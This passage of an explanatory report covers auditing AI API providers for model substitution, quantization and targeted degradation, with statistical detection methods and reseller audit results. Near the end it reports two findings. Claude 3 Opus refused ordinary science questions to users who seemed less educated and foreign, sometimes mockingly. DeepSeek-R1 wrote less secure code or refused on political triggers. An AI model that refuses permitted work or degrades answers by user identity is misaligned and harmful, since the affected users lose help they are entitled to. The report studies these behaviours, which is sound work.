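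Model Equality Testing detected 8-bit copies of two large Llama models when the copies answered every request. When a copy answered only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate. The best software method used the probabilities behind each token, which some endpoints return with the text. But providers can stop returning these probabilities, and an auditor needs the model's weights to know what they should be. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably and in general against a determined provider, and recommended secure hardware instead.

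These cases are mostly the hardest for an auditor to detect, but they are often not the worst for users. An 8-bit copy that scores within half a point of the original breaches the contract if the customer paid for full precision, but it would rarely ruin anyone's work. A substitute that gives much worse answers usually writes differently enough to be easier to detect. Mixing is the more serious problem, because one bad answer in five could do a lot of damage.

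### Fingerprints from one word

Language models can't choose at random, and in 2026 researchers used this known weakness to make audits much cheaper. When Bruckner asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 favored 53. Each answer takes only one token, and the pattern over many answers can be used like a fingerprint to identify the model.

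Bruckner collected fingerprints from 165 models in July 2026 for $34. The full set has ten tasks, such as naming a random color or flipping a coin, in each of four languages. The distance between two fingerprints is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, averaged over the tasks. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, their divergence is 0.31. The distance was typically 0.14 between two batches of answers from the same model and 0.46 between answers from two different models.

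With a suitable cut-off, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of substitutes. With only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, about 120 requests, both error rates rose to 10.6%. Even the lower rates may be too high for accusing anyone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were serving a substitute, the full version would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 that were serving the genuine model. The method makes more sense as a cheap first screening, with a more thorough test of the endpoints it flags. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, because the reasoning changes what the final word measures.

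Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published a similar test in October. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, compare the endpoint's answers to each question with stored reference answers, and get a p-value for each. They combine the five with the formula

T = average of tan(π × (½ − p))

which gives most weight to very small p-values. If four questions have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0005, the first four contribute nothing to T, but the fifth contributes so much that the combined p-value is 0.0025. An ordinary average would be 0.4 and would hide the evidence.

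Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, including closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. In every case, the substitute answered all the requests. Changed settings could also make an endpoint fail the test even when it served the right model.

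### Catching a provider that substitutes only some answers

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test to detect providers that mix answers from the named model with answers from a substitute. IRIS prompts the endpoint for random digits, bits or short strings, and a classifier examines 179 features of each reply, such as how often the same symbol appears twice in a row. IRIS flags the endpoint if more replies look unlike the named model's than an endpoint serving only that model would be likely to produce.

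The team simulated such providers with replies from 17 commercial models. When a substitute answered 30% of 80 requests, IRIS caught it 85% of the time on average, with false positives in 1.7% of audits. This average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too similar for the test to separate reliably. If IRIS never caught a substitution in those pairs, its average detection rate over all pairs would be 68%.

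IRIS can also estimate what share of requests the provider diverts. If 2% of honest replies and 60% of the substitute's replies count as tells, and the auditor finds tells in 20% of all replies, the diverted share is (20 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 31%. The auditor needs a fingerprint of the substitute to make this estimate. Without one, IRIS can give only a minimum.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately ignore changes to temperature and reasoning effort, arguing that these bring a reseller no extra profit when customers pay by the token. That reasoning doesn't apply to flat-fee subscriptions. A user whose provider quietly lowered the effort, as OpenAI briefly did with Sol, would need a different test.

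### How many requests does an audit need?

Zhang and colleagues also derive how many requests an auditor must send to catch partial substitution. Let e be the share of requests that the provider diverts, and q the chance that a diverted answer is recognizably foreign. Each request then has a chance of e × q of exposing the provider. The chance that n requests all fail to do so is

(1 − e × q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−e × q × n)

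If the auditor accepts a chance d of missing the substitution, setting the right-hand side equal to d gives

n = ln(1/d) / (e × q)

Suppose a provider diverts 10% of its requests to a model whose answers are recognizable 20% of the time, and the auditor accepts a risk of 5%. Then n is 3.0 / 0.02, or about 150 requests. If the provider diverts only 1%, the auditor needs about 1,500. With 10% diverted, reducing the accepted risk from 5% to 1% only raises the number from 150 to about 230.

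The formula assumes that a single answer that seems to come from a different model is enough to flag the provider. But the advertised model's own answers sometimes look that way too. If one in 100 does, an audit of 150 requests would flag an honest provider 78% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5% in an audit of that size, the rate must be no more than about one in 3,000.

If the auditor can't find such a clear signal, it can require several suspicious answers before flagging the endpoint. If one honest answer in 100 looks foreign, a threshold of five in 150 reduces false alarms to about 2%. But the chance of catching the provider that diverts 10% of requests then falls from 95% to about 44%. Raising it above 95% again takes about 600 requests, four times the number given by the formula.

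Substitutes closely related to the named model are even harder to detect. If their answers seem to come from another model only slightly more often than the named model's own answers do, the auditor has to measure a small difference between two rates. Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests, so when the provider halves the share of requests it sends to the substitute, the auditor needs four times as many requests instead of twice as many.

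### Honest endpoints don't all answer alike

A test's false alarm rate depends on which differences between hosts count as honest. Hosts choose their own default temperature, limits on unlikely tokens and system prompts, and many don't document them. When Zhang and colleagues compared hosts of the same published model, IRIS distinguished the hosts in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in precision and software. But a test that flags nearly every host is of little use to a customer who wants to know whether a host swapped the model.

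Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often a system prompt alone makes a test wrongly report a substituted model. They kept the weights and settings of five small models the same and tried three system prompts on each: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Model Equality Testing gave a false alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, and the ranking test did in 8. The single space alone triggered Model Equality Testing for three of the five models. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but such differences in input are common. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% did not format requests the way the model's developer specifies.

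Their own test gives the model several equivalent tools, such as three ways to add a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks instead of comparing text. A system prompt changes this choice less than it changes the wording of an answer, and the test raised only one false alarm. It caught every complete swap among 36 models, but it missed a provider that answered half of its requests with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o.

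*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that allows for the different settings an honest provider might use. An endpoint counts as honest if its answers fit the named model under any of 16 to 19 reasonable settings. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, once each, and uses a copy of the model to calculate how likely the model was to write each answer.

Every token has a surprise value, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with 1% has 4.6. The copy also shows how much surprise to expect in an answer that it wrote itself, and how much this normally varies. The score of an answer is

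z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer with a total surprise of 58, where the auditor expected 40 with a standard deviation of 5, has a z of 3.6.

If a host uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all of its answers will look surprising. To correct for this, the auditor tries temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to about zero. This makes an honest host's answers look normal again. Answers written by another model usually stand out at any temperature, so the auditor counts the answers with a z above 3.

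To set the limit, the auditor generates honest answers under each of the reasonable settings and finds the count that 95% of honest audits don't exceed for each setting. The highest of these counts becomes the limit. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

The presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written, was one of the settings that mattered most. Qwen's developer applies one on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of the list of settings, their test flagged this endpoint in 26.9% of audits, although it was serving the genuine model. With penalties included, the figure fell to 3.5%. Across all 26 endpoints with ordinary settings, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%.

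The test's power depends heavily on which model the provider substitutes. The table gives the chance of catching a provider by sending 200 requests, for three shares of diverted requests.

| Named model and substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (short answers) | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash (short answers) | 29% | 83% | 100% |
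| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the older Qwen3.6-27B from another host (short answers) | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same older model from the same host (long answers) | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same older model from its developer's platform (long answers) | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by Gemma-4-26B (long answers) | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The audits cost less than 16 cents each, plus a few minutes on one AI chip. When Mei and colleagues gave Model Equality Testing and the ranking test the same list of honest settings, neither caught a provider that diverted 10% of its requests. They had adapted both tests to short answers and a small budget, but a separate trial with a setup closer to the original Model Equality Testing also caught nothing. Each setting on the list can only raise the limit for flagging a provider or leave it unchanged, so allowing for more kinds of honest behavior also makes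 dishonest providers harder to catch.

Listing the acceptable settings also means judging what customers are owed. Mei and colleagues included quantized copies, so their test isn't meant to catch a host that serves one, although a customer who paid for full precision might object. And one host that openly documents its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

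### How far the newer tests answer the criticism

Since Cai and colleagues' evaluation, tests have improved most clearly at detecting providers that substitute only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that substituting a fifth of the answers was enough to defeat Model Equality Testing, while API-TAIL detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. These results aren't directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues used 8-bit copies as substitutes and API-TAIL used different models. Mei and colleagues also covered only two named models, both with published weights. False alarms from honest differences have become rarer for those two models, but only because the auditor can list the likely settings and run the model under each one.

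The newer tests still mostly miss mild quantization, and none can establish the cause of a difference. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or another change to the serving stack. An auditor who flags an endpoint has reason to ask the host for an explanation, but not proof of fraud.

All these calculations also assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. If it recognizes them and answers with the real model, e in the formula is zero for the auditor, whatever it is for customers, so sending more requests doesn't help. Tests that use ordinary questions are harder to recognize, but Zhu and colleagues had not tried theirs against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. The auditor's e is also zero if the provider weakens answers only on topics the auditor doesn't ask about.

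### When there is no trusted copy

The ranking test and API-TAIL can't check a reseller of a closed model, because they need the model's weights. The other tests need only answers, which the auditor can collect from the developer's official endpoint. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, and all nine matched the official endpoint.

Even some published models have no obvious reference to test against, because their developers don't serve them. For these models, *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that continuously compares endpoints, uses the best full-precision endpoint it can find and marks the result as second-tier. If that endpoint has a fault, honest hosts will appear to deviate.

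An auditor who suspects the developer of a closed model of substituting it has no independent reference. Comparing Claude on Anthropic's own service with Claude on Amazon's cloud could reveal a fault that affects one more than the other, as the routing error of August 2025 did. But Anthropic supplies the model to both, so a weakness in the weights would appear in both and the comparison would not reveal it.

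Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones. The comparison can show that something changed, but not whether the cause was a substitution, a fault or an ordinary update. It also requires answers from before the change, and none existed for Fable 5 because Anthropic's hidden safeguard was active from the day the model launched. Only Anthropic had the weights, so only it could run the model without the safeguard and measure the difference.

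## What have audits of third-party hosts and resellers found?

Most published audits test companies that serve someone else's model, because auditors can usually find a reference for comparison. These audits have often found answers that differ from the developer's. Among hosts of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, most of the differences that have been explained came from software faults and wrong settings. The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers of closed models, but nobody has a reliable figure for how common it is.

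### Who sells access, and who can check them

If a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run the model and sell access to it. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Both the developer and outside auditors can check these hosts.

Gateways give programmers one account for many models and pass each request on to a host. OpenRouter can choose the host by price, response time or throughput, according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025). Successive requests may therefore go to different hosts, but a programmer can also tell OpenRouter to use only one, so each host can be tested separately. Gateways can check hosts too. In the Hacker News discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, someone who runs a gateway called Glama wrote that it had removed all third-party hosts because some were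 "obviously lying about their quantization", but gave no measurements.

Unofficial resellers sell access to closed models such as GPT-5, against the developers' terms and often in countries where the developers don't offer them. A customer would need the official endpoint to compare its answers with the reseller's, but many customers use a reseller because they can't access that endpoint.

### Shadow APIs in research papers

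Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these resellers shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which programs send requests). They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two AI conferences in 2024. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses and found more papers and services, bringing the total to 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four services have since closed.

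The team audited three of the 17, choosing popular ones that offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It tested eight models at each, or 24 endpoints. One service buys from more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered or reduced in capability. The team tested only those labelled as official, so the results may overstate that service's quality.

The main test, LLMmap, compares an endpoint's answers to a set of questions with those of 60 known models and picks the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but much less closely than the official endpoint did.

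Only some of the 11 mismatches look like cost-cutting. Four endpoints resembled small open-weight models. The GPT-5 endpoints at two services, for instance, resembled GLM-4-9B, which has 9 billion weights. Two endpoints for DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled the version that answers without reasoning, and another DeepSeek endpoint resembled an older release. The other four resembled more expensive models than the ones advertised. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5, which costs five times as much. A reseller would normally lose money that way, so the test may have confused closely related models, or the service may have carelessly routed requests to the wrong model.

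The GLM-4-9B matches are doubtful too. Those two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small should do far worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model, solved 3.3% of the problems when the team ran it, and even GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than GPT-5, solved 14.4%. Model Equality Testing also flagged both endpoints, so their answers probably did differ from GPT-5's, but GLM-4-9B may just have been the nearest match in the library.

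Quality fell most at endpoints that passed the identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through each of the three services. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the services than through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced. Since the scores were almost the same at all three services, the resellers may also have shared a supplier or mishandled the same setting. Other gaps were much smaller. One service averaged 2.6 points below the official endpoints on mathematics and science questions.

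A high price didn't guarantee quality. One service charged OpenAI's full price for a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, and about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across the 24 endpoints, price relative to the official price didn't predict the loss of accuracy, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

How much this matters for a research paper depends on what the paper claims. If it compares two ways of writing prompts, the comparison may still hold as long as the same model answered throughout. A claim about GPT-5 itself fails if another model wrote the answers. In safety research, using a reseller can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Under one jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a paper that relied on a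 reseller would have made the model look safer than it was.

The audit can't identify which of the 187 papers are wrong. It ran from September to December 2025, more than a year after the conferences where the search began, and an address in published code doesn't prove that the results came from that endpoint. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers record the endpoint's address, the model version and the date. They also advise testing the endpoint before use and repeating a short test every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change its supplier at any time.

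### Other audits of resellers and gateways

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten unnamed commercial gateways, nine of which sold GPT-5. Their classifier recognized 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. It recognized at least 89% of answers from five of the nine gateways, but only 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% from the other four. A gateway's hidden instructions could make genuine GPT-5 answers harder to recognize, so these percentages don't measure the share of requests that reached GPT-5. Still, the instructions would have to change the answers a lot to lower the figure to 13%.

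The team also checked the bills for GPT-4o. Eight gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, one overcharged by 7.6%, and another overcharged by 62.8%. The classifier identified 90% of that last gateway's answers as GPT-4o, so its customers seem to have mostly received the model they paid for.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested endpoints with questions about obscure facts on which a model always gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Most of the seven sold expensive closed models, where substitution would save the most money. The test raised no false alarms in 16 trials with genuine models.

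### One open-weight model, many hosts

In 2024, 11 of 31 Llama endpoints failed Model Equality Testing, but the test couldn't show why. Some of the causes are known in later comparisons of hosts, because the hosts or the developer investigated.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran AIME 32 times on each of 11 hosts of gpt-oss-120b. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the results. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. The medians for the other five were 90% for Parasail, 86.7% for Groq, 83.3% for Amazon, 80% for Microsoft Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI.

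Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the reasoning effort customers chose and always used medium. Customers who chose high effort got the same answers they would have got if Microsoft had lowered the setting to save money, but a Microsoft employee publicly explained the fault and said it was fixed. CompactifAI's score probably comes from compression. The company openly sells heavily compressed models that it says cost 50% to 80% less to run. Selling them openly isn't substitution, but the company's claim that they "retain original accuracy" is hard to reconcile with a score of 36.7%.

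By August 20, Azure and Groq had reached 93.3%. Amazon had fallen to 80%, and Google, new to the comparison, scored 83.3%. The blogger ndurner notes in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon was also 6.3 points behind the leading host on a science test, and that later results were better. OpenAI added a compatibility test to the model's public code so that hosts could check their own set-ups.

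Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K2 models, publishes its own checks of how hosts handle tool calls, which a model uses to have other software do something, such as look up a flight. A tool call must follow an exact format, and one missing field can make it fail. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's endpoint and how many of its calls have a valid format.

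On November 15, 2025, five of the 12 companies serving one version of Kimi K2 produced only valid calls. For four others, including Together and Baseten, about 72% to 73% of calls were valid. Moonshot got similar results when it tested vLLM (76%) and SGLang, another open-source serving program (73%), so the four companies' scores don't necessarily mean they served a cheaper model. They probably lacked guided encoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. Moonshot advises hosts to add this step.

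A host could also do well with one version and worse with the next. All of DeepInfra's tool calls were valid with this version, but only 87% were valid with the newer Kimi K2 Thinking, tested on the same day. More unusually, Nebius's model made 644 tool calls where Moonshot's made 1,274. A formatting error alone wouldn't explain that difference, and the check doesn't identify the cause.

Moonshot was responsible for some of the failures. Its own endpoint silently corrected the labels of earlier tool calls before the model saw them, so a host that ran the same weights without this step could get worse results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces other failures to the chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and advises hosts to use the corrected version. In April 2026, Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reported that many complaints about poor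 benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, but that differences between hosts were also widespread. The company now works with serving-software developers, gives hosts early access to new models and plans a public leaderboard.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own endpoint as the standard. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes that endpoint for its better tool calls. The format check is still fairly easy to trust, because a call either fits the required format or doesn't, and Moonshot has published the test program and half of the test requests. Similarity to Moonshot's endpoint is a weaker measure of quality, since a host could differ from it without being worse.

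If a host fixes a problem quickly and explains it, as Microsoft did, the problem probably wasn't a deliberate way to save money. The case is harder to classify when a host knows about a problem but leaves it because fixing it would cost money.

### How common is substitution?

BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of substitution than the academic studies. Over two weeks in April 2026, BazaarLink ran 625 tests on 171 reseller endpoints. It found at least one sign of substitution at 10 of them, and repeated signs at 2 of the 149 with enough data. BazaarLink has a commercial interest in this market, and it doesn't name the endpoints it tested or explain how it chose them.

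| Audit | What it tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three popular shadow APIs | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on six platforms | 7 (25%) |
| BazaarLink, any signal | 171 reseller endpoints | 10 (6%) |
| BazaarLink, repeated signal | 149 reseller endpoints | 2 (1.3%) |

Tests make mistakes, so the share of endpoints flagged can differ from the share that make substitutions. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them with the formula IRIS uses to estimate the share of diverted requests.

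In trials on three genuine and three substituted endpoints, LLMmap had a false-positive rate of 3% and a detection rate of 95%. Correcting the 46% in the shadow-API audit for those error rates gives (46 − 3) / (95 − 3), or about 47%. But the genuine endpoints in the trials didn't have a reseller's hidden instructions, and a system prompt alone made two other tests raise false alarms in more than half of Wang and colleagues' trials. If such instructions raised LLMmap's false-positive rate to 30%, the corrected share would be about 24%.

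BazaarLink's lower figure is even more sensitive to false alarms. In its trials, the test caught 17 of 18 substitutes and raised no false alarms on six genuine models. But a test with a 6% false-positive rate would make no errors in six such trials 69% of the time, and it would flag about ten of 171 honest endpoints. All ten of BazaarLink's signals could therefore be mistakes. Counting only repeated signals removes many false alarms, but it could also miss a reseller that uses a substitute model for only some answers.

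None of the audits used a random sample of the market. The 24 shadow endpoints belong to only three services, and if one operator substitutes models carelessly, several of its endpoints will probably fail an audit together. The audits also count endpoints rather than requests, so they don't measure how much traffic is affected. For example, only one reseller in 20 might substitute its models, but that reseller could handle half of all requests.

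## Why is degradation aimed at certain topics or customers harder to detect?

Most auditors send every endpoint the same general material, such as exam questions, Wikipedia passages or requests for a random number. A provider that weakens its answers only on one subject, or only for certain customers, would pass nearly all of these tests. Fable 5 with its original safeguard would probably have passed too, because little of the test material concerns building frontier models.

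### Searching for a rare trigger

Anthropic expected that safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent random ordinary requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of getting even one weakened answer:

n = ln(1/0.05) / 0.0003 ≈ 3.0 / 0.0003 ≈ 10,000

This calculation uses the formula for partial substitution and assumes that the auditor recognizes every weakened answer. If the auditor recognized only one in five, the audit would need 50,000 requests. Flagging a provider on a single weak answer also risks false alarms. Keeping that risk below 5% in an audit of 10,000 requests would require undegraded answers to look weak no more than about once in 200,000.

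Users may not notice that an answer has been weakened. In a comment under the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a user describes asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper and getting Opus 4.8 instead. By then the switch came with a notice. The user wrote that the work was good and that nothing except the notice would have revealed the switch.

When individual answers don't stand out, the auditor must detect a tiny shift in the average. Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 8 requests to detect a substitute that handled 40% of traffic, and 64 for one that handled 5%. They didn't test shares near 0.03%, but extrapolating their results to that share gives about 11,000 requests if the number needed is inversely proportional to the share, and about 1.8 million if it is inversely proportional to the square of the share. Benchmark scores are even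 less useful. If a model normally solves 80% of problems and fails every one that the filter catches, its score falls to 79.98%. An auditor would need about 44 million problems for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

Auditors need far fewer prompts when they can target the right topic. Suppose an auditor knows that the trigger has to do with training large models, and the filter catches 60% of the auditor's prompts on that subject. If weakened answers are obvious, four prompts give a 97% chance of detecting at least one. If the auditor recognizes only one in five weakened answers, 24 prompts give a 95% chance.

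In June 2026, auditors knew where to look because Anthropic had described the trigger in the system card. Without that description, they would have had to guess. Hiding the filter also prevents auditors, as much as attackers, from finding its boundaries by trial and error.

An auditor who guesses the right subject may still miss the degradation by asking in the wrong language. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested language models on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as the events at Tiananmen Square. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or gave slanted answers when asked the same questions in Chinese.

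The auditor also needs to ask about the right subject within politics. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 differed from the baseline models in all ten categories, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about US politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. The study measured how far answers were from those of the mostly Western baseline models, not how accurate they were. It also doesn't establish whether the difference between the two versions came from a filter, hidden instructions or different weights.

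An auditor could in principle test every combination of topic, language and customer type, but this would create false alarms. Fifty topics, ten languages and 20 kinds of customer make 10,000 combinations. If the auditor tests each at a false-positive rate of 5%, an honest provider will fail about 500 of the tests. Retesting those 500 combinations with new prompts would leave about 25 failures, and a third round would leave about one.

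### Comparing two accounts

If the auditor suspects that the weakening depends on who is asking, it can run a paired-account audit, sending the same tasks from two accounts that differ in only one respect, such as the subscription plan, country, employer or stated purpose. For example, it might recruit an engineer at an AI company and another at a furniture maker, both with the same subscription, and have them submit the same programming tasks.

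The number of tasks depends on the size of the gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, each account needs

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The auditor needs about 356 tasks per account to tell a success rate of 70% from one of 60%, and nearly 1,400 to tell 70% from 65%. If the provider weakens only one task in ten, a ten-point gap on those tasks becomes a one-point gap overall, and the auditor needs about 33,000 tasks per account to detect it. The auditor therefore still needs to guess the topic, even with paired accounts.

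The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but both accounts receive the same tasks, so the auditor can pair the results by task. Both accounts succeed on easy tasks and fail on hard ones, so only the tasks with different outcomes are evidence of a difference in quality. Suppose both accounts succeed on 55% of tasks, only the first succeeds on another 15%, and only the second on another 5%. The success rates are still 70% and 60%, but a test that uses the pairing needs only about 155 tasks.

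A gap in answer quality between two accounts can have several causes other than the customer's identity, such as the time of day, since answers can vary with how busy the server is. The auditor can control for this by sending each task from both accounts at the same time.

Stored memory can also make answers differ between users. Many chatbots save details about a user and add them to later conversations. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that models adapted to a user sometimes gave answers that matched the user's history instead of the facts. However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on exam questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and found that information about the user did not significantly change how often eight of the nine agreed with the mistake. An auditor can avoid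 the effects of memory by using new accounts with memory switched off, but this would also hide any degradation that depends on a customer's history.

Providers also test new features on some of their users, as OpenAI did with lower reasoning effort for Sol. If such a test includes 10% of accounts, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of the auditor's two accounts is in it. Running more tasks won't help, because every task from that account uses the same altered configuration. The auditor needs several accounts of each kind, and should also compare identical accounts to see how much they differ by chance.

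Version changes can also produce large gaps. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and later re-released it under the same name with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the success rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33% between the two releases on tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software. It fell by only two points on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software, and hardly changed on a separate test of agents. An auditor who tested one account before the re-release and the other after it could have concluded that the provider was discriminating against one customer, when the model had changed for everyone.

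Some targets are too narrow for auditors to test with paired accounts. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a provider could aim a hidden change at a demographic group, a political party or a single person, and reverse it quickly. An auditor can recruit party members but can't easily recreate one journalist's account, including its payment details and years of conversations. The journalist could send the same tasks from a colleague's account, but would have little reason to do so without already suspecting degradation.

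Auditors can reach more kinds of users by working together. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a system in which several auditors each question a model and exchange summary statistics. Together they cover a larger and more representative set of queries than one could alone, and they share the cost. This helps detect gaps between large groups, but an average over thousands of users would still hide how one person is treated.

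### Gaps that need no policy

Even if a carefully controlled test shows that a model gives one kind of user worse answers than another, the cause may be the model's training and not a decision to treat them differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short user biography before each multiple-choice question, using 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one biography, Alexei wrote in imperfect English that he came from a small Russian village and had little schooling. Others described scientists with doctorates.

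In one experiment, the biographies differed only in education and country. The table gives the share of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| Highly educated American | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Less educated American | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
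| Less educated Iranian | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points with the less educated Iranian's biography, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama's fell by at least 11 points with every biography, and was lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Llama's drop on these questions may have come from the presence of a biography rather than from its content.

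Part of Claude's drop may have come from refusals, which the team did not count as correct. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions asked without a biography. It refused to tell a less educated Iranian which radioactive process nuclear power plants use, but answered correctly for everyone else. According to MIT News' *Study*, 43.7% of the refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. Some replies imitated broken English.

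Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models learned human prejudices from their training data. The people who rate answers during training may also have contributed, because raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their beliefs. Training that discourages misleading answers may also have taught Claude to withhold information from users who seemed unlikely to understand it. These would all be side effects of training, and the study contains no evidence that a provider chose to give these users worse answers.

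The biographies were close to caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a memory feature could give a model similar details without the user typing them. All three models tested came out in 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports a similar experiment with code. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added a few irrelevant words about the customer to the system prompt, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of such words, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model then judged how secure the code was. A person checked 85 of the answers and found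 that the judge had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

Without any added words in the prompt, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned the industrial control system in Tibet. With a system prompt in which the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, ran the customer's organization, the model refused to write code 45% of the time. In some of these cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. In a follow-up, the model built a website for a Uyghur group that left its administration page open to anyone. The website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

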